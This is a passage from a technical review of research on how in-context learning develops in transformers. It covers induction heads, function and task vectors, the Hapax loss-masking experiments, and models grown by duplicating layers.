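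*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* gives more direct evidence from three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In prompts that pair sentences with made-up labels, about twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the label that follows it. In one test, replacing an example's sentence with one from the other class lowered the correct label's margin by 2.87 nats, of which 2.35 came through the information used to match labels to the query. Replacing it with another sentence from the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats.

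These prompts always contain the right label, so the models can use the pairs to find a label to copy. In the OLMo 2 checkpoints, copying a repeated label came first, and heads that match the query's class to the stored classes came last. The 1-billion-parameter version learned to copy repeated labels but never developed these matching heads, so learning to copy isn't enough for this kind of matching.

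It's also unclear how closely the small network's final circuit resembles FV heads, because Minegishi and colleagues measured attention and accuracy but not FV scores. The second layer's FV score would be easy to calculate throughout training in a network this small. If the layer's output worked like a function vector, the score should rise when the network starts to bind pairs.

### When one strategy reuses parts of another

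In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) tested whether parts of one circuit can speed up learning of another. They trained a two-layer transformer to label an image that followed two labelled ones, much as in their earlier study of induction heads, but this time they gave each of the 12,800 classes a fixed label.

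The network first learned to copy the matching image's label with an induction circuit. Much later, it switched to a hybrid strategy of choosing whichever of the two labels in the context it had memorised for the query's class, regardless of which image that label was next to. The researchers told the strategies apart by swapping the two labels. A network that copies then gives the swapped label, while one that uses the hybrid strategy still gives the label from training.

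This roughly reverses the order that Minegishi and colleagues found, since the hybrid strategy also reads labels without binding them to items. In their problem, reading labels gets only about 75 per cent right, so the network has to go on to bind each item to its label. Here, the memorised label is always one of the two in the context, so reading labels is enough. Neither order is a general rule for how transformers develop.

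During the switch, the first layer stopped attending to the previous position and began attending to the current one. The second layer barely changed. When Singh and colleagues replaced the second layer of earlier checkpoints with the one from the end of training, the checkpoints behaved almost as before, except those from the very beginning of training. The same second-layer heads therefore served both strategies.

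The researchers tested whether this overlap speeds up learning by changing the labels at random between sequences, so that only copying worked. A new network made little progress for a long time. But a network given the second layer and output weights from the end of the original run learned quickly, even though that run had finished with the hybrid strategy.

Those weights might still have contained traces of the original run's copying phase, so the researchers trained another network on data that allowed only the hybrid strategy and transplanted its weights instead. Weights taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences let the network that received them learn to copy, but earlier and later ones didn't. The useful parts had probably not formed yet in the earlier weights, and the later ones had become too specialised.

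A simple mathematical model reproduces how the strategies both help and compete with each other:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\lVert a^* b^* c^* - abc \rVert^2 + \mu\right)\lVert d^* b^* c^* - dbc \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert ad \rVert^2$$

Here *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are vectors that the model learns, stars mark their target values, and the products are tensor products. Copying and the hybrid strategy both need *b* and *c*, so progress on these helps both. Copying also needs *a*, and the hybrid strategy needs *d*, but the last term penalises having *a* and *d* at the same time. In simulations, copying comes first because *a* is smaller and quicker to learn. Copying later fades because *μ* leaves some loss that only the hybrid strategy can remove.

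If *μ* is zero, copying persists. This result motivated an experiment that made copying easier in the real network by using the same image for the query and its matching example. The network continued to copy.

These experiments show that learning one strategy can speed up learning another, but they tested the opposite direction from the one that matters here. The hybrid strategy, which doesn't involve inferring a task, helped the network learn to copy. Those two strategies also shared the second layer, whereas induction and pair binding share the first.

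The same method could test whether copying helps with task inference. One could train a network on the copying version of Minegishi and colleagues' problem, transplant its first layer into a new network, and train that network on the three tasks. It would probably learn faster, because the first layer would already bind each label to its item. As a control, a second network should get a first layer that learned to attend to the previous position without copying, for example by naming the item just before each label. If both networks learned equally fast, the benefit would come from binding labels to items, and copying would be only one of several ways to learn that.

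## When task vectors appear in small transformers trained from scratch

Attention patterns show where a small transformer gets its information about a task, but not whether it stores the task in a single task vector that an experimenter could move to another prompt. Researchers have tested this too, but when they ask when a task vector appears, they can mean at what point in training, at which layer of the model, or after how many examples in the prompt. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, mainly studied layers and numbers of examples. Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, followed task vectors through training.

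### Moving a task into an empty prompt

Yang and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style transformer with 3 layers and 4 heads per layer for 300,000 steps. Their main problem was linear regression. Each input *x* is a list of six random numbers, and each task is a list of six weights *w* that determines the output:

$$y = w \cdot x = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i x_i$$

A prompt contains up to 63 inputs with their outputs, all generated with the same weights, and the model must predict the output for a new input. The researchers also trained models on sinusoidal regression, where the output is sin(*w* · *x*), and on a modular-offset problem, where the input *x* is a whole number from 0 to 999 and the output is the remainder when *ax* + *b* is divided by 1,000. *a* and *b* can each take three values, which gives nine tasks.

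Their test for a task vector adapts the one that Hendel and colleagues used:

1. **Extract.** Run the model on a placeholder token followed by worked examples, and save the activation at the last example's output in some layer.
2. **Insert.** Run the model on the placeholder and a new input, with no examples, and overwrite the placeholder's activation in the same layer with the saved one.
3. **Measure.** Compare the model's prediction with the correct output. Repeat this for every layer and keep the layer with the lowest error.

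On linear regression, the average squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for a prediction made without task information. The model did slightly better when its prompt included the examples.

The vector seems to carry some information about the exact weights, as well as the cluster they come from. There are six clusters, each centred on a task in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. An error of 1.2 without task information fits a standard deviation of 1/4 around each centre. (Yang and colleagues give 1/4 as the variance, but that would make the error about 2.3.) If the standard deviation is 1/4, a vector that identified only the cluster would leave an error of 6 × 1/16, or about 0.38, but the error was 0.25.

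However, this result used 50 demonstration prompts per task. With only one, the normally trained model's vector was no better than random prediction. A single prompt's activation probably mixes the task with details of that prompt's examples, and these details largely cancel when averaged over many prompts. Function vectors are also averages over many prompts, so they may represent a task more cleanly than anything the model computes on one prompt.

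### An arrow between input and output

Yang and colleagues tried three prompt formats, and task vectors appeared only in the one with a placeholder at the start and nothing between each input and its output. When they put an arrow token between input and output, as Hendel and colleagues had done with language models, they found no task vector with any of four extraction methods. Adding a placeholder at the start as well made no difference.

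In the format that worked, each input attends mainly to the output just before it, and each output attends to itself and the previous output. The model seems to keep a summary of the task at the outputs and update it with each example. Yang and colleagues suggest that large language models store the task at the arrow because they have learned from ordinary text what an arrow means, whereas in a small model trained from scratch the arrow is just an extra position.

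*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. It showed mathematically that task vectors can form at arrow tokens in a simplified transformer with linear attention. But the models did no better with arrows than without, so the vectors didn't help with the regression. The vectors became useful when tokens were randomly dropped during training, because a summary at the arrow could replace a lost example. Such a summary may be of little use when the model can always read its examples.

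### Which layer, and after how many examples

The best layer for extracting the task vector was usually the second in the 3-layer model. It was the third in a 6-layer model trained on sinusoidal regression, and most often the fifth for the modular-offset problem. So the best layer depends on the task as well as the model's size.

Yang and colleagues then varied the number of weights in linear regression from four to nine and the number of layers from three to eight. Task vectors were clearest with four to seven weights and three to five layers, though still noisy in most cases. They were also clearest around the point where more examples stop reducing the error much. For instance, with five weights and four layers, the vector worked best after about four examples and then became less useful, although the model kept predicting well.

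The researchers think that a deeper model can work out the answer directly from all the examples, without first storing the task in one place. Two of their other experiments fit this explanation. Quadrupling the width of the activations, which gives the model more capacity, made task vectors less distinct in both regression problems. Limiting attention to the last few tokens made task vectors more stable but slightly reduced accuracy. A model that can't attend to early examples has to carry forward the information from them.

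Depth doesn't always make task vectors less distinct, though. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) found clear task vectors in a 16-layer model trained on linear regression with only three possible sets of weights. That model could learn all three tasks in advance and only had to recognise which one applied. Yang and colleagues drew new weights for every prompt, so their model had to estimate them each time.

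With a few fixed tasks, the effect of adding examples is also easier to describe. In one of Yan and colleagues' experiments, each task is a loaded die and the prompt is a series of rolls. They found that the activation at position *t* is approximately

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average activation at that position, $\theta_k$ is the task vector for die *k*, and $\nu_{s_t}$ represents the latest roll. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ add up to 1 and closely follow the posterior probability that die *k* produced the rolls so far. In a made-up example, suppose one die lands on six half the time and two others each do so a tenth of the time. After one six, the first die's weight should be 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1), or about 0.71, and after two it should be about 0.93.

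When Yan and colleagues set these weights themselves, the model's predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture of dice. So more examples make the task vector purer in this model, whereas in Yang and colleagues' regression models, more examples eventually made it harder to find.

Yan and colleagues saw something similar in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They gave it statements by one of three personas and treated each persona as a task. As the number of statements increased from 0 to 128, the weight on the correct persona rose from 1/3 to 0.95.

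### Forcing a task vector to form

Since normal training often leaves the task spread across layers, Yang and colleagues added a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big[ \underbrace{\ell\big(M(P_i),\, y_{i+1}\big)}_{\text{examples in the prompt}} + \underbrace{\ell\big(M(z, x_{\text{test}};\, \tau_i),\, y_{\text{test}}\big)}_{\text{only the vector}} \Big]$$

The first term of the loss is the usual error $\ell$ of the model *M* on a prompt $P_i$ with *i* examples and a new input. For the second term, the researchers take the activation $\tau_i$ at a preselected layer after the *i*-th example, insert it at the placeholder *z* in a prompt without examples, and measure the error again. Training therefore encourages the model to encode all its information about the task in that one activation.

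In 8-layer models, predictions from an inserted vector were almost random after normal training. With the extra loss, they were nearly as good as predictions from 63 examples if the chosen layer was in the middle of the model or later. The extra loss barely changed how well the models did with examples in the prompt.

The extra loss helped more on prompts unlike those in training. Models trained with it did better when the rule changed after a few examples in the modular-offset problem, or when a square root replaced the sine in sinusoidal regression. They were also less affected by random labels on sequences from artificial languages. But when the researchers tripled the weights in linear regression, the models trained with the extra loss did worse than the model trained without it.

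The normal 8-layer models solved the regression problems from examples even though the researchers could hardly find a task vector in them. Early Pythia checkpoints may also infer tasks in a way that no single vector or head captures, which could be one reason few-shot accuracy starts to rise long before function vector (FV) scores do. A low FV score at a checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the model can't yet infer tasks.

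### Encoding a task and using it

To find out when task vectors form during training, Han and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on linear regression with 16 weights, only four of which were non-zero in any prompt. These four always made up one of four non-overlapping groups, and the model had to infer which one. Identifying the group reduces the number of examples needed to find the weights' values from as many as 16 to about four.

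In the main run, the error for the first group dropped sharply at around epoch 10 (an epoch is a fixed stretch of training). The errors for the other three fell together in two smaller steps, at around epochs 10 and 40. The activations in layer 5 changed at about the same times:

| Point in training | Activations in layer 5 | How the model solves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first drop | The groups overlap | As a regression with 16 weights |
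| Epoch 20 | The first group is separate, and the other three overlap | Two methods, one for the first group and one for the rest |
| End of training | All four groups are separate | A regression with four weights, different for each group |

Han and colleagues tested the last column by replacing the layer-5 activations on one group's prompts with another group's average. At epoch 20, swaps among the three overlapping groups barely changed the error or slightly reduced it, while swaps between them and the first group raised it sharply. By the end of training, every swap between groups raised the error. The model learned to encode each distinction between groups at about the same time it learned to use that distinction.

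Like the parts of an induction circuit, an encoding and its use do little without each other, so one would expect them to develop together. But Han and colleagues made the swaps at only two points in training, so they could have missed a short delay between encoding and use.

The staggered order is less reliable. In one of three repeat runs, the errors for all four groups fell together. With six groups instead of four, the model learned one after about 100 epochs, another after about 200, and the remaining four at around 300. Averaging over all six would hide these separate steps, and the average FV scores in Pythia may hide similar ones.

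When groups overlapped, the model never fully separated them. Han and colleagues used eight groups in two sets of four, with overlap only within each set. The two sets separated around epoch 5, when the error fell steeply, but the groups within each set stayed mixed. Many tasks in ordinary text are related this way, so language models may not have a distinct vector for each one.

### Encoding and use in language models

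Han and colleagues also studied OLMo 7B checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 500,000. They measured task decodability, which is how often the ten most similar activations from other prompts correctly identify a prompt's task. Task decodability and few-shot accuracy rose gradually together.

Unlike the FV score, task decodability doesn't depend on what later layers do with the encoding. If the model had encoded tasks long before it could use them, decodability should have risen well before accuracy. It didn't, which is some evidence against the idea that FV scores in Pythia rise late only because later layers can't yet use the encoding. But the evidence is weak because the tasks were different. Half asked for the first noun, verb or other part of speech in a sentence, so the answer was always in the prompt. The other half were operations on binary numbers. Induction heads had also probably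 formed by step 1,000, so we can't tell from these checkpoints whether task encoding began before or after them.

In a finished language model, the two abilities can improve separately. Han and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) either the first or the last ten layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and separately tried a more helpful prompt:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Parts of speech: decodability | Parts of speech: accuracy | Binary operations: decodability | Binary operations: accuracy |
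|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First ten layers fine-tuned | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last ten layers fine-tuned | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| More helpful prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Fine-tuning the last ten layers raised accuracy on binary operations by 40 points, even though it couldn't change decodability, which the researchers measured in an earlier layer. On parts of speech, the prompt made decodability nearly perfect but raised accuracy by only 9 points. A model may start encoding tasks and using those encodings at the same time in training, but either ability can later limit its accuracy.

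### What one vector can carry

Dong and colleagues argue that an inserted task vector acts like a single worked example, made by adding up the original examples in different proportions. In their linear transformer, the model then estimates the rule from that one example, with input $x_{tv}$ and output $y_{tv}$:

$$W = y_{tv}\, x_{tv}^{\top}$$

This matrix has rank one, so its output is always a multiple of $y_{tv}$. Such a rule generally can't handle a task that runs in both directions. Suppose *W* turns *x* into *y* and *y* back into *x*. Both must then be multiples of $y_{tv}$, so *y* = *cx* for some number *c*. Applying *W* twice multiplies *x* by $c^2$ and must also return *x*, so *c* is 1 or −1. The only two-way tasks that work are copying the input and reversing its sign.

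Dong and colleagues tested whether language models have the same limit by giving Llama 7B tasks that run in one direction and tasks that run in both. A two-way prompt might contain "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the answer is "d".

| Task | Vector, forwards | Vector, backwards | Vector, both directions | Examples in prompt, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
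| Present tense to "-ing" form | 95% | 97% | 41% | 80% |
| English to French | 84% | 70% | 35% | 54% |
| Antonyms | – | – | 73% | 83% |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 98% | 100% |

On the two-way letter task, the vector usually led the model to the right letter but not to the right case. Copying and antonyms are the exceptions, as the theory predicts if antonyms are roughly the same vector with opposite signs. A simpler explanation for antonyms is that the model may have learned them as one task, because "give the opposite" is the same instruction in both directions and is common in ordinary text. For French, the model also has to work out the query's language.

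The proof applies only to linear attention, and real models could use a vector to trigger much more complicated computations in later layers. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version is also less specific, describing a task vector as a single example "distilled from the original ones". Still, the accuracies show that one vector can fail on a task the model does perfectly from examples. FV scores could miss this kind of task inference at any point in training.

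### Tasks with almost nothing to copy

In linear regression, the inputs are random real numbers that practically never repeat, so an induction head would have no earlier match to find. Yang and colleagues' model still formed a usable task vector, so task vectors don't always need a copying stage.

The modular-offset problem is less clear. A prompt has up to 63 examples drawn from 1,000 numbers, so on average about 3 per cent of its inputs have already appeared in it. That is close to the lowest rate of repeated pairs at which Aoyama and colleagues saw induction heads form, although their training text was very different. When an input repeats, copying its earlier output always gives the right answer. Yang and colleagues didn't measure induction scores, so their offset models may have learned to copy.

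Gibson and colleagues trained a network to predict the next symbol in sequences generated from tables of probabilities. They prevented an induction head from forming by making the second layer attend equally to every position, so it couldn't search for earlier copies of the current symbol. With wide enough activations, the network still learned to predict sequences from tables it had never seen, by storing their statistics in a task vector. A network can therefore learn to infer the task without an induction head, even on a problem that an induction head solves well.

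Yan and colleagues used similar sequences but made three tables much more common in training than the rest. Early in training, the network's predictions were consistent with recognising known tables. When training included enough rare tables, the network later shifted towards counting what had followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence, as an induction head does in this problem. Task recognition can therefore come before something like copying, the reverse of the order in Pythia.

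Copying could still help language models. Every prompt in these experiments demonstrates a task, so the training loss directly rewards task inference from the first step. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) points out that such studies also test models on the same format they were trained on. Language models instead learn from ordinary text, where lists of worked examples are rare and repeated phrases are common. Copying might help most there, by giving a model heads that already attend to earlier answers when few training examples reward task inference.

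## Training a model with little reason to copy

The scaffold hypothesis is the claim that learning to copy helps a model learn to infer abstract tasks. A good test of it needs a language model trained on ordinary text, where copying is often useful and task inference rarely is. In the most direct test so far, *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (since retitled *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*), Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained such models but removed the reward for copying. If copying is required, as the strong form of the hypothesis says, these models should fail at abstractive tasks. They copied far less than normal models, but they learned abstractive tasks at about the same time and about as well.

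### Skipping the tokens that copying would get right

The method is called Hapax, after *hapax legomenon*, a linguist's term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The training text stays the same, and the model still reads all of it. But the loss skips ("masks") every token that completes a pair of tokens already seen in the same context. If $x_j$ is the *j*-th token, the skipped positions are

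$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j)\ \text{for some}\ i < j \,\}$$

and the loss is the average over all the others.

If each word and the full stop in "The cat sat on the mat. The cat sat down" is one token, the loss excludes the second "cat" and the second "sat", because the pairs "The cat" and "cat sat" have occurred before. It includes the second "The" and the word "down", because neither completes a repeated pair.

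The word "down" also shows that Hapax penalizes copying as well as not rewarding it. An induction head at the second "sat" would promote "on", which followed the first "sat", and this would raise the loss. The same is true of every token that counts toward the loss, because the loss skips correct repeats. If the current token has occurred before, whatever followed it then must be wrong now. This penalty affects how the model does on several of the tests.

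Şahin and colleagues trained a normal model and a Hapax model, each with 1 billion parameters, using Pythia's settings and dataset, the Pile. Each run lasted 19,900 steps and covered 41.7 billion tokens, of which the Hapax model skipped 13.2 billion, or 31.7 per cent. Both models learned from the same 28.5 billion tokens that copying can't predict, and the normal model also learned from the rest.

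A model might still learn to copy from near-repeats. For example, "National" with and without a space in front are different tokens, but the normal model represents them by similar vectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.84 (1 means the vectors point in the same direction). A stricter variant, Thresholded-Hapax, therefore treats two tokens as the same if their similarity is above 0.3. The researchers chose this low threshold to be sure of catching near-repeats, and it excluded 52.5 per cent of all tokens from the loss.

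### Why they changed the loss and left the heads alone

Şahin and colleagues first tried to suppress induction heads directly. In one attempt, they added a penalty to the loss for the average induction score of all heads. When they measured the score on random sequences, the model learned to avoid the induction pattern there but kept copying in ordinary text. When they measured it on the training text, induction scores fell on both the training text and random sequences, but the model could still copy random tokens. Its heads had learned to attend one position past the induction target. A previous-token head would have moved information about the target to that position, so attending there was probably enough for copying.

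In another attempt, they trained a model with 160 million parameters and reset any head to random weights once its induction score passed 0.3. The model ended up with three times as many induction heads as a normal one. When they also reset the optimiser's record of past updates for those heads, training stalled and every head's induction score rose. The models kept learning to copy as long as the loss rewarded it.

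### How much copying survived

To measure copying, the researchers gave the models 25 random tokens, repeated them, and checked whether the models predicted the last token of the repeat. At step 5,000, the Hapax model was right 13.3 per cent of the time and the normal model 93.7 per cent. In a control run that lasted only 5,000 steps, the researchers excluded random tokens from the loss instead, and accuracy was 93.5 per cent. So the Hapax model copied badly because of which tokens were excluded, not because it had fewer to learn from.

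By the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy was 66 per cent below the normal model's, or about a third of it, compared with about a seventh at step 5,000. The stricter variant, which skips near-repeats, ended 89 per cent below the normal model, so near-repeats may have taught the Hapax model some copying.

On repeated passages from Wikipedia, the Hapax model's accuracy rose early in training and then fell. Accuracy also rose when the passages weren't repeated, so the early rise wasn't due to copying. The later fall is expected from a loss that penalises copying.

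Performance was also worse on extractive tasks, where the answer is in the prompt. Şahin and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the two models on most of these tasks, and the Hapax model did worse on all but one of them.

In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads passed an induction score of 80 per cent, compared with only one in the Hapax model. The scores of most of those 12 heads rose suddenly early in training and then fell, while induction scores in the Hapax model rose gradually over about 1,800 steps.

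Even these scores overstate how much the Hapax model copies. For each of the ten heads with the highest induction scores, the researchers replaced the head's output with its average and measured how the probability of the correct token changed. Six of the ten had been lowering that probability, compared with two in the normal model. These heads attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, but they make the model less likely to predict it.

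### Abstractive tasks

The researchers then tested the models on 34 abstractive tasks with five worked examples in each prompt. Twenty-six came from Todd and colleagues, and the other eight involved translating single words into English. Because a model can do some of these tasks partly by copying labels, they ran every task a second time with the right answer kept out of the examples. The table gives average accuracy, including for two larger models that they trained on 52.4 billion tokens.

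| Model | Ordinary examples | Right answer kept out |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, 1B | 20.6% | 15.1% |
| Hapax, 1B | 19.5% | 22.1% |
| Thresholded-Hapax, 1B | 10.9% | 12.8% |
| Normal, 2.8B | 23.0% | 18.4% |
| Hapax, 2.8B | 25.2% | 30.3% |

With ordinary examples, the two main 1B models performed about equally well. Of the 22 tasks with a statistically significant difference, the Hapax model did better on 13. When the examples did not include the right answer, it did better on 26 of 28.

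The timing is more informative than the final scores. If copying were a necessary first step, the Hapax model should have started improving on these tasks later. With the right answer kept out, both models began to improve at about the same point. Şahin and colleagues repeated the 1B comparison from two other random starting points, on different hardware and for 18,000 steps. Both times, the normal and Hapax models stayed below 3 per cent until step 3,000 and then improved together.

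These curves also help explain the early few-shot gains in Pythia, where Yin and Steinhardt saw accuracy start to rise at around step 1,000. Their examples could include the right answer. In a normal model trained with the same settings, accuracy was still close to zero at step 3,000 when the answer couldn't be copied from the examples. Much of the early gain in Pythia was therefore probably label copying, though the two sets of tasks aren't identical.

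The Hapax models' advantage when the right answer is kept out of the examples is harder to interpret, because this setting suits a model that has learned not to repeat itself. This is clearest in sentiment classification, which has only two labels. If the right answer is "positive", all five examples must be "negative", so a model can answer correctly by avoiding the label in the examples, without understanding the review. In this setting, the 2.8B Hapax model scored 86.7 per cent and the normal model scored 20.6 per cent. With ordinary examples, where both labels have usually appeared, the Hapax model scored 28.8 per cent, well below the 50 per cent it would get by choosing a label at random.

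So ordinary examples favour the normal model, and keeping the right answer out favours the Hapax model. The fairest comparison is on tasks whose answers rarely repeat, where the two settings give nearly the same scores:

| 2.8B models | Normal | Hapax |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into English, eight languages | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| Past tense, plurals, antonyms and synonyms | 36.1% | 41.8% |
| Capital cities | 48.7% | 61.4% |

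The Hapax model did better on all three, but it may not have been better at inferring tasks. A normal model can also fail by repeating an answer from an earlier example, and some of the Hapax model's lead may come from making this mistake less often. Normal models of this size tend to repeat themselves. When the researchers had GPT-4o-mini judge text written by the 1B models, it rated 84 per cent of the normal model's passages as not fluent, and in the examples they give, that model soon fell into loops.

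The stricter variant did much worse on average. This could be evidence for the scaffold hypothesis that removing more of the copying harms task inference, but the variant also lost over half of its training signal. That included many tokens that had little to do with copying, because a similarity threshold of 0.3 catches loosely related tokens. The variant still beat the normal model on most translation tasks. When translating from Spanish, it got 14.2 per cent right, against 7.0 per cent for the normal model. The researchers suggest that words in different languages usually fall below the threshold, so the loss still counted them.

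Thresholded-Hapax also named 29.1 per cent of capital cities, about the same as the normal model, although it could hardly copy. This is perhaps the best evidence that a model can do an abstractive task with almost no copying. To find out why it did badly on other tasks, one could train another model for the full 19,900 steps while skipping 52.5 per cent of tokens at random. If that model did just as badly, the missing training signal would explain the poor results.

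### What the token-loss difference was measuring

Olsson and colleagues found that token-loss difference, a model's loss at the 50th token minus its loss at the 500th, jumps when induction heads form. In the two repeat runs, the normal models' difference jumped to a peak of 0.45 nats at step 1,600 and then stayed at about 0.42. The Hapax models' difference stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became steadily more negative, which means they predicted the 500th token of a text worse than the 50th, while getting better at abstractive tasks.

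To see how this can happen, split the average loss at position *t* into two parts:

$$L_t = q_t\, C_t + (1 - q_t)\, N_t$$

Here $q_t$ is the share of texts in which copying would predict the *t*-th token, $C_t$ is the average loss on those tokens, and $N_t$ is the average loss on the rest. The share grows with *t*, because a longer text has more to repeat. Suppose that it's 10 per cent at the 50th token and 35 per cent at the 500th, and that $N_t$ is 3.5 nats at both positions (all of these numbers are invented). For a model that copies well, with $C_t$ = 1.0,

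$$L_{50} - L_{500} = 3.25 - 2.625 = 0.625$$

The difference is large, even though this model gains from context only by copying. If it couldn't copy and $C_t$ were also 3.5, the difference would be zero. If it had learned to avoid copying and $C_t$ were 4.0, the difference would be about −0.13.

Şahin and colleagues checked this by recalculating the measure using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th token nor the 500th. The normal model's token-loss difference then rose gradually, without the jump, and was not statistically different from the Hapax model's. Both models gradually learned to use context in ways other than copying.

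This means that the jump at the phase change, though real, reflects how often ordinary text repeats itself and provides little evidence about when a model starts to infer tasks.

### Function vector heads still form

In an appendix, Şahin and colleagues report that the Hapax model developed function vector (FV) heads, which they identified with Todd and colleagues' test. Removing these heads hurt performance on abstractive tasks more than removing the heads with the highest induction scores did, as Yin and Steinhardt found in normally trained models. The Hapax model also had concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of whole words, with scores similar to the normal model's.

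Şahin and colleagues don't discuss when the Hapax model's FV heads formed, how high their FV scores were, or whether the same heads had high induction scores earlier, all of which matter to the question of head conversion. The appendix therefore shows that FV heads can form when training discourages copying, but not that they form as early or become as strong as in a normally trained model.

Only one head in the Hapax model ever had an induction score above 80 per cent, so if the model has several FV heads, most of them can't have started as very strong induction heads. They might still have had moderate scores, in which case a weaker form of the conjecture that FV heads develop from induction heads could hold. If they never scored higher than a typical head, they would resemble the FV heads in Pythia that had low induction scores at every checkpoint.

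This should be fairly easy to find out, because the researchers saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. One could plot the FV and induction scores of both models' final FV heads throughout training, at far finer intervals than Yin and Steinhardt's eight checkpoints allowed.

Şahin and colleagues also removed previous-token heads, which carry out the first step of the induction circuit in a normal model. Removing just the top two brought the normal model's accuracy close to zero. The Hapax model lost less accuracy, and the stricter variant lost even less. The researchers conclude that Hapax training spreads few-shot learning over more heads.

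This is a hint that copying affects how task inference develops in normal training, even if task inference doesn't require it. A model that learns to copy early might build its later abilities on the few previous-token heads it uses for copying, while a model that doesn't has to build them another way. But previous-token heads also do other jobs, such as joining the pieces of a word that spans several tokens, and the normal model may rely on two heads for those jobs too.

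### Matching tendencies in the starting weights

The Hapax model's loss never rewards correct copying, so it's odd that any of its heads have high induction scores. Şahin and colleagues suspected that induction-like attention appears almost by itself once earlier layers provide information about the previous token, and they tested this in an untrained model.

At step 5,000, the normal model had a strong previous-token head in layer 4 but no induction heads up to that layer. Inserting layer 4's outputs from this checkpoint into the same model at step 0, when all its weights were still random, raised its highest induction score from 0.076 to 0.122. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.028 on this test.

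A score of 0.122 is still very low, but the three heads with the highest scores after the swap were also among the top five in the fully trained normal model. If these three had been chosen at random from the 88 heads in the layers after layer 4, the chance that all of them would be in the top five would be less than 1 in 10,000. Two of the Hapax model's top three heads also rose in this experiment, and the two models had started from the same random weights. So some heads seem to have a tendency to match from the start, which training then strengthens.

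The experiment used only one set of starting weights, and being close to layer 4 might make a head more likely both to respond to the swap and to become an induction head later. Even so, the experiment suggests a plausible source for the weak matching that remains under Hapax.

The Hapax loss may itself be another source, because it can reward matching even while it discourages copying. For every token that counts in the loss, the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token are wrong predictions, so a model can lower its loss by finding those tokens and making them less likely. This requires the same matching step as induction, followed by the opposite output. The six heads that push against the correct token in the copying test do this.

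### Is weak matching enough?

Models can apparently learn abstractive tasks without abruptly forming many strong induction heads. The Hapax models did so from three different starting points at 1 billion parameters and again at 2.8 billion. An early version of the paper concluded more strongly that copying "is not essential for abstractive tasks". The researchers now describe the link between induction circuits and abstractive learning as "weaker than previously hypothesized", which is easier to defend because their models never stopped copying completely.

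A little copying could still be enough for FV heads to form. The main Hapax model kept about a third of the normal model's ability to copy random tokens, and one of its heads had a very high induction score. Matching may also matter more than copying. An FV head has to find the answers in the worked examples, which is easier to learn for a head that already finds earlier matches, whether it promotes or suppresses them. Hapax doesn't test this possibility because it still gives the model a reason to match. The stricter variant, with weaker matching and almost no copying, comes closer to testing it, but its low accuracy on most tasks makes it hard to interpret.

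The results also don't settle whether copying helps in normal training. Removing 13.2 billion tokens from the loss has at least two effects. The model learns less about copying, and it can devote more of its capacity to everything else. If copying helped somewhat and the extra capacity helped about as much, the normal and Hapax models would perform about equally well, as the 1B models did. To separate the two effects, one could instead remove tokens from the loss that are just as easy to predict, but not by copying. This would free up a similar amount of capacity without discouraging copying.

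A more basic limitation is that the models were bad at most of the tasks. Their scores averaged about 20 per cent but varied widely. On antonyms with ordinary examples, even at 2.8B, the normal model got only 2.3 per cent and the Hapax model 7.9 per cent. For tasks this hard, the comparison gives little evidence about whether copying matters.

The runs are also short. In Pythia, average FV scores start to rise at around step 16,000 and keep rising until step 143,000. The 1B models stopped at step 19,900 and the 2.8B models at about step 25,000, so they cover only the beginning of that rise. If copying early mainly strengthens FV heads later in training, these runs would have missed that effect. Training each 1B model to step 143,000 would take about seven times as long, or roughly 4,100 A100 hours compared with the 576 that Şahin and colleagues used.

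## Training runs that multiply, transplant or delay induction heads

Hapax training made copying less useful, whereas several groups have trained models that copy earlier or more strongly. If copying helps a model learn to infer tasks, these models should develop function vector (FV) heads sooner, or develop stronger ones. Most of the groups measured only copying and overall prediction. The main exception is *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, which tracks both induction and FV scores through training. In its largest comparison, the model that finished with the highest induction scores had lower FV scores than a normal model.

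### Growing a model by copying its layers

The researchers trained three models with about 3 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, in the same order:

- The normal model had 36 layers from the start.
- The grown model started with four layers and reached 36 after the researchers duplicated its middle four layers eight times.
- The looped model had only 28 layers but ran eight of them twice, so each token still passed through 36.

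In all three models, FV heads emerged later than induction heads. This is useful support for the order Yin and Steinhardt found, because these models differ from Pythia in data, tokeniser and design. But both studies use the same FV score, so both could overstate the delay.

In the grown model, the 12 strongest induction heads at the end of training descend from four of the original heads. Ten of the 12 descend from 2.9 and 2.10 (heads 9 and 10 in layer 2, counting from zero), which already had high induction scores before the first duplication, at around step 2,760 of 42,400. The other two ancestors had low scores at first and developed induction later.

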